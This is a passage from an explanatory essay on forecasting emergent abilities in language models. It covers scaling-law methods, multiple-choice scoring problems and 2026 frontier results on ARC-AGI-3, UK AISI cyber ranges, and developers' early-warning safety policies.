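OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation, though impressive, used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. This excludes the problems on which an ability would seem to appear suddenly. The average logarithm of the pass rate also differs from the headline score. If a model always solves one problem and solves another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 50.5%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a rate of only 10%. Converting one to the other requires forecasting how pass rates are spread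 across problems.

OpenAI also gave an example of a trend that would have misled a forecaster. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model judges whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy had fallen as earlier models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

OpenAI did not publish its full method, so outsiders cannot check how much the result depended on the company's choices. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested a similar curve by fitting it to models below a series of compute limits. For the benchmark and models tested, forecasts were useful if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the error grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

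### Fine-tuning to move the jump

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a particular task, is another way to get a measurement from a model that scores at chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a smaller scale than models given only a few solved examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on more examples lowers that scale further.

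Like Du and colleagues, they measured scale by pretraining loss L. They approximated performance by a line that is flat until the loss falls to E and then rises:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the starting level, A is the slope, and E is the point at which the ability appears. They then let E depend on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k(ln D)^α + C

This is their "emergence law". To use it, they fine-tune many checkpoints of a small model on different amounts of data, fit all the constants at the same time, and set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. With the invented values k = 0.1, α = 1 and C = 1.5, the ability appears at a loss of 2.35 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples and at 2.12 after 500. With five examples in a prompt, the law predicts that it appears at a loss of 1.66. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.0 could observe the first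 two points and calculate the third.

Snell and colleagues tested the law on OpenLLaMA, an open family of language models. They fitted it to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. They counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true point of emergence, and the predictions for all four tasks succeeded. They then left out the later checkpoints to measure how far ahead the method could predict.

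| Task | Furthest successful forecast, in multiples of training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 4.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9 |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 |

These lead times are short, and the tolerance is wide. On the scaling curve for Meta's Llama 2 models, 0.15 nats separate a model with 70 billion parameters from one with about 325 billion. Smaller models improve faster with size, so 0.1 nats covers a narrower range for OpenLLaMA, but it is still a noticeable part of the lead. The tests were also not blind, because Snell and colleagues knew where the abilities had appeared, and they compared alternative formulas on the same four tasks. On school mathematics, one forecast failed even though another from weaker checkpoints had succeeded.

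They also forecast how large Llama 2 would have to be for ability to emerge on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. Llama 2 solved 0.04% of the problems with 7 or 13 billion parameters and 0.16% with 70 billion. The emergence law predicted around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the jump. It might speed up a change inside the network or only bring out an ability that is already there. They also expect the method to work less well for agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, because these have to combine many skills. The method also needs training examples of the ability. For a dangerous ability, a developer may not have these or may not want to create them. But if a small model does show a dangerous ability after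 fine-tuning, that is already a warning, because anyone with its weights and suitable data could do the same.

### Using scores on other tasks

Forecasters can also replace the score with a quantity that changes more smoothly. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, derived one from public benchmark results, without training any models. They looked for a few underlying quantities that would account for the scores of 77 models from 21 families. One quantity, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the first quantity rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

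They then used an S-curve to predict scores on other tasks from these three quantities. Combining many model families fills in the gaps between model sizes that made earlier jumps look steep. On four BIG-bench tasks from the list of emergent abilities, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, the S-curve fitted to weaker models predicted the stronger models' scores well. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse, probably because different families get different results from the same compute.

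In a stricter test than most, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with good results. They also used models that scored more than 10 points lower than GPT-4 to predict its performance on two collections of agent tasks. That evidence is thinner because they held back only one model, GPT-4, on one collection and two, including GPT-4, on the other.

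However, the method predicts one score from a model's scores on other tasks, so the larger model has to exist already. Ruan and colleagues clarified this after publication. An evaluator could use the method to decide which abilities to test in a new model, or to notice that a score is surprisingly low. To forecast an ability of a model that nobody has trained, a developer would first have to predict the model's general scores from compute, within a single family, and then predict the ability from those scores. Errors in the first step would carry over into the second.

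### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Even when a model's loss falls smoothly, its score on a multiple-choice test can be hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem through the steps of scoring. The evaluator takes the probability the model gives the right answer among all possible texts, then divides it by the total probability of the listed options. The answer counts as correct if the right option has the highest share.

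The later steps depend on the wrong options as well as the right one. If the right option has a share of 0.4 and three wrong ones have 0.2 each, the model is correct. If a single wrong option has the remaining 0.6, the model is wrong. A larger model can also do worse on a question while giving the right answer more probability:

| | Right option | Strongest wrong option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
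| Smaller model | 0.02 | 0.01 | Correct |
| Larger model | 0.04 | 0.05 | Wrong |

A forecaster who tracked only the right option would see its probability double and expect the model to remain correct.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the model's score. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options, only about 40% of questions did. Scoring each answer as either right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

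That last drop is partly an effect of the measurement. Even if the answers to a question switch cleanly from wrong to right as models grow, the correlation between correctness and the rank order of compute can't exceed about 0.87, and it exceeds 0.75 only if the switch comes in the middle half of the models. This effect doesn't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, which happened before any answer was marked right or wrong.

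These shifts in probability among the wrong options may not cancel out the way ordinary measurement noise does when an evaluator averages over many questions. The Brier score smoothed some of the jumps in the dispute over metrics, but it also depends on the wrong options and did not restore the lost predictability. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option of each question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which suggests this might work. But for any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude.

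### How far a small-scale curve reaches

All forecasts based on model size depend on a curve fitted to small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that loss follows a regular law even in models with 4 million parameters, if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. No reliable law was visible when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size. The law appeared but was imprecise with 64 combinations, and was accurate with 256. Such a search is practical because one training run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

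A law fitted to models with 4 to 34 million parameters correctly predicted the loss at 268 million. Over longer distances, small sampling errors grew into large differences, mainly because small models say little about the level at which the loss will flatten out. Two invented curves show the problem. Let C be compute, measured in units of the smallest run:

loss = 1.5 + 1.5C^(−0.1)

loss = 2.0 + C^(−0.175)

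Between C = 1 and C = 100 the curves never differ by more than 0.03, so it would be hard to tell them apart with a modest set of runs. At C = 1,000,000 the first gives a loss of 1.88 and the second 2.09. If an ability requires a loss below 2.0, it would appear at about C = 59,000 on the first curve and never on the second.

Lourie and colleagues had this problem themselves when they compared two placements for a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep its internal signals at a steady size. One design seemed to win at very large sizes when they let each design's curve flatten at its own level, but the other stayed ahead when they made both curves flatten at the same level.

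Even a perfect forecast of loss would be only the first step in forecasting abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have similar abilities when trained on the same data. A developer can therefore compare two designs by their loss without predicting any particular ability. Individual tasks are harder to forecast, and Lourie and colleagues cite a finding that as few as 39% scale reliably. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes slightly more encouraging work, in which emergent tasks were harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable.

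### Knowing what to measure

In online discussions of AI risk in 2022, some people argued that sharp changes in ability need not be surprising. They said an ability can jump because something changes abruptly inside the network, because a model trained by reinforcement learning suddenly starts to have successes it can build on, or because the test doesn't register gradual progress. In each case there may be something to observe beforehand, so if an ability still surprises everyone, it will probably be because nobody measured the right thing.

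The progress measures for grokking and Howe's alarm for copying both relied on a mechanism that researchers had already worked out, so they are no help in forecasting an ability that can only be explained in hindsight. For PassUntil and fine-tuning, a developer needs to know only which task to test and how to recognise a success. These methods still miss any ability that nobody has thought to test, and the result on accelerated emergence shows that measuring the right task can still give too low a forecast.

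The argument is strongest for abilities people can name in advance, such as finding security flaws in software. When testing for these, researchers can avoid the mistake of sampling too few answers or not trying fine-tuning. For abilities nobody has listed, the case for optimism is mostly a hope that broad combinations of skills improve more smoothly than individual skills.

### When size is no longer the right variable

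A forecast from size assumes that the developer will train the larger model in the same way as the smaller ones. A change in training data alone can shift the point at which an ability appears. The two versions of OpenLLaMA that Snell and colleagues compared differ only in their training text, yet the second began to beat chance on MMLU at a higher loss on a shared test text. The emergence law correctly predicted which version would beat chance first, but only after the researchers had fitted it to each version separately. They warn that the law may also fail for other architectures, or for models that learn from another model's outputs.

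Training a model to reason by reinforcement learning causes a larger problem, because a small difference between two starting models can become a very large one. In the simplest case, one adjustable number θ controls the success rate, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training moves θ in the direction that raises p. The speed of learning is then

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

When p is small, learning is extremely slow because successes are rare. Suppose one model starts with a success rate of 0.01% and another with 0.1%. After 1,000 units of training time, the first reaches 0.011% and the second about 10%. Before training, both would probably have scored zero on a 100-question test. Practical algorithms often rescale the learning signal, which makes the contrast less extreme, but the starting success rate still matters. A developer could measure the starting rate before reinforcement learning begins, using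 a method like PassUntil. Predicting the result would also require a second curve, fitted to models already trained the same way.

Extra computation at the time of use changes a model's score without further training. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer, making 100 independent attempts raises the success rate to 63%. Ruan and colleagues could predict the gains from letting a model write out its reasoning and from taking a vote among several answers, but they did not test fine-tuning or heavier computation at the time of use.

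Tools can remove the difficulty that the curve measured. GPT-3's accuracy at addition fell steeply as the numbers got longer, but a model with a calculator only has to copy the numbers correctly and read off the result. A curve fitted to unaided addition would be almost useless for predicting how well that model adds. To forecast the performance of a larger model with tools, a developer would have to test the smaller models with the same tools, number of attempts and further training that the larger one will have.

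## Frontier models in 2026: which gains came with warning

Changing a model's tools can change its score almost as much as switching to a new model. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a non-profit that builds puzzle tests for AI, measured both effects on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of turn-based games. People can solve every game. The games come without instructions, so a model has to learn what the controls do and how to win by playing.

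### Model gain and harness gain on ARC-AGI-3

A harness is the program that shows the game to the model and passes the model's moves back to the game. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, the best score was 0.50% in March 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6), 30.16% in late July (Claude Opus 5) and 62.7% in September (GPT-6 Astra). Astra scored 99.9% on another harness the same day.

The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores with both harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons before each move.

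| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the other one. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra scores 55 points higher than Sol. Switching Astra from the Standard harness to the other one, at maximum effort on both, adds 36 points.

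The gains from the richer harness and the new model depend on each other. Five weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping Sol's reasoning and compressing its conversations had tripled its score. If the tripling started from 7.8%, Sol reached about 23%. That is a gain of about 16 points, compared with 36 for Astra from much the same change. On the richer harness, the new model would then account for about 75 points.

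The July post was a useful warning that the official scores understated what models could do. In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level on the official harness, while Sol solved all six on OpenAI's. But readers could not have calculated the next model's score on the Standard harness from the post. Opus 5's score of 30%, six weeks before Astra, was a better indicator of that. In March, every model scored below 1%, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

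ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" and describes an almost binary pattern within games, in which a frontier model plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands the mechanics. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve, but Astra used fewer than the median person on 96% of levels. If each game flips from unsolved to solved, how steeply the total score rises depends largely on how similar the games are in difficulty. The score on a benchmark of 100 equally hard games would jump even if the underlying skill grew steadily.

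### Half of a simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, publishes scores that show partial progress. Its test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

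| Model | Attempts finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Not stated |

If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completed each step with probability p would finish p³² of its attempts, the same compounding as in exact-match scoring. A modest improvement in p, from 0.963 to 0.984, would then have doubled the finishing rate from three attempts in ten to six.

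The averages suggest that the steps are not equally hard. If every step had the same success rate of p = 0.963 and an attempt ended at its first failure, attempts would average 18 completed steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, while the formula gives 12. Opus 4.6's average of 16 corresponds to p = 0.953 and a finishing rate of about 22%, yet it finished none of its ten attempts. That would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so it is only a hint, but both results are what we would expect if many attempts fail at a few hard steps late in the sequence.

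There are other reasons to doubt that the steps are independent. A model can retry a failed step, and what it learns about the network early on helps it later. AISI also found that models kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so many attempts probably ended because the budget ran out. The reliability of 0.963 therefore summarizes one test at one budget. Ten attempts also leave the true completion rate uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for three finishes and 26% to 88% for six.

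No model finished an attempt until April 2026, when the number of finished attempts jumped. Partial progress had given about two months' warning, since Opus 4.6, released in February, completed 16 of the 32 steps. This didn't show when a model would finish, because nobody could tell from those 16 steps how hard the other 16 would be for the next model.

The first version of Mythos Preview never finished AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", but the later checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI notes that a later version of the same model can change results as much as a new release can. An evaluator who tests each model only once could miss such a gain.

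### From no successes to nothing but successes

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both Astra models had solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra had 11, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

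The test conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that safeguards were disabled, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI still regards the result as a lower bound. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the simulation "was solved the first time we used it".

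The older simulation, "The Last Ones", could not have given much warning of the improvement from Sol to Astra. The Decoder reports that Sol nearly completed all 32 steps of the simulation, which left little room for a better model to score higher. Sol's success rate on Zero Energy was zero. The improvement came at a level of difficulty between the two tests, which neither of them covered.

The security company Irregular tested Sol and Astra on tasks that filled part of the gap. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the FrontierCyber tasks use real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests complete attack workflows.

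| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Success rates here roughly doubled on three of the tests, rose 4.5-fold on the easy tasks and stayed at zero on the hardest. Zero Energy alone suggests that an ability appeared with no earlier trace, whereas Sol's scores of 14% to 27% on these tests are a sign that it already had some of that ability. A forecaster can also work from such scores, since a rate of 15% can rise or fall.

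### Trend lines and expert forecasts

Evaluators can combine many tasks into a trend instead of following one test. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes human experts. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks at 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" both trends.

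A rough calculation shows how far the trend underpredicted progress. Under AISI's test conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months would bring that to about 45 minutes by April 2026. This estimate is uncertain because it starts from a single model, and the true trend may be higher. But Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt.

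AISI could not measure the new horizon precisely, because its longest task takes 12 hours and the two models solved nearly every task. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and could not calculate a horizon without that limit. AISI leaves open whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

METR, which tracks time horizons for software tasks, had a similar problem. It described its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026. From METR's data, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 at 80% reliability, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. Mythos Preview therefore hardly changed the trend in software, although it went well beyond the trend in cybersecurity.

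Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, an even broader average that combines many benchmarks into one score, changed less. By Epoch's figures, it rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch had measured before. A forecaster who extended the index's earlier trend would have predicted Astra's general level well, but not the jump on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8% to 62.7% between two OpenAI models.

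Human forecasters did no better than trend lines. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and forecasters with good track records, wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026, according to cursdeguvernare.ro, but progress was still faster than they predicted. All of these misses were underestimates, but the list is probably biased because surprises get more attention than predicted progress that failed to arrive.

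Open-weight models trail the leading closed models in cybersecurity by a fairly regular interval. AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months for a recent open-weight model, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. Network defenders can therefore treat a closed model's result as a warning of what attackers may soon be able to download. This warning is getting shorter, and it depends on open developers being able to repeat each gain.

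### Early warning in developers' safety rules

In AI companies' safety rules, "early warning" usually means testing for abilities that a model should have somewhat before it reaches a dangerous level. The company defines that level, chooses the tests, and repeats them often enough that no model goes from failing them to reaching the dangerous level between two rounds.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) and aimed for a sixfold safety margin. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for "early warning evaluations" at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. A 2025 revision added an alert threshold, a score at which a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. Both companies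 have since changed their rules. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite relies on published risk reports and safety roadmaps.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by risk, with "High" below "Critical". Mathrubhumi reports that in cybersecurity, the Critical label means a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI gave Astra this label in September 2026 and delayed public access. Outsiders therefore had warning from OpenAI's own tests three months before AISI published the Zero Energy result, but only about a model that already existed.

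A margin measured in compute works only if ability grows fairly regularly with compute. A sixfold margin is larger than the compute gap in any of Snell and colleagues' successful forecasts from fine-tuning. The margin also doesn't cover gains that need no extra training, such as the 36 points Astra gained from a change of harness. To cover those, a company would have to repeat its tests whenever the tools change, using the best tools available.

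Under these frameworks, the companies compare test scores with a fixed threshold and add expert judgement. None of the frameworks relies on indicators from the theory of phase transitions, such as rising variance or slower recovery from disturbances. Leaving these indicators out is reasonable for now, given how they performed in small networks.

### What OpenAI published in November

In November 2026, OpenAI published internal measures that outsiders could use to follow progress between releases. One set tracks how often its coding agents complete research tasks on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

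The shorter tasks give some warning about the longer ones. If both success rates rose steadily, agents reached 35% on the shorter tasks around late June and on the longer ones in October, a little over three months later. Four rounded estimates from the developer itself are weak evidence for a rule, and the averages combine very different results. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An evaluator who wants to know when agents can handle a whole research project should probably track the necessary skill at which they are weakest.

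The other measure is closer to a control parameter. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers track log-perplexity, the average loss in predicting held-out text, which here is OpenAI's own code. The middle column below converts log-perplexity into the geometric mean probability a model gives the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

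| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | New results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further major abilities, kind unknown |

Pachocki says that solutions to open mathematical problems began to arrive one after another once OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, and that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. In his forecast for 0.68 to 0.70, he likewise doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and he thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. Du and colleagues had the same difficulty with their loss threshold.

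The measure also misses gains from outside pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values, although they came almost three years apart and reasoning models were developed in between. Log-perplexity alone would therefore have shown little of the enormous improvement in that period. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning raises a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity.

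Another problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this text. If it is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the loss that a model can still remove, but if it is 0.3, the same step removes only 15%. One therefore cannot tell from the published numbers how large the advance was.

Comparing companies is also difficult. According to thezvi, Microsoft could report a directly comparable value of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model only because it had access to OpenAI's test text and uses the same tokens. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits that no developer crosses until monitoring methods improve, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he has not set a first limit or a date.

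Pachocki writes of thresholds but offers no evidence of a phase transition in the strict sense, such as growing fluctuations near 0.76. OpenAI could still make his forecast testable. Before any model reaches 0.70, it could publish a list of tasks that current models fail, with a probability for each, and then test checkpoints on either side of the window.
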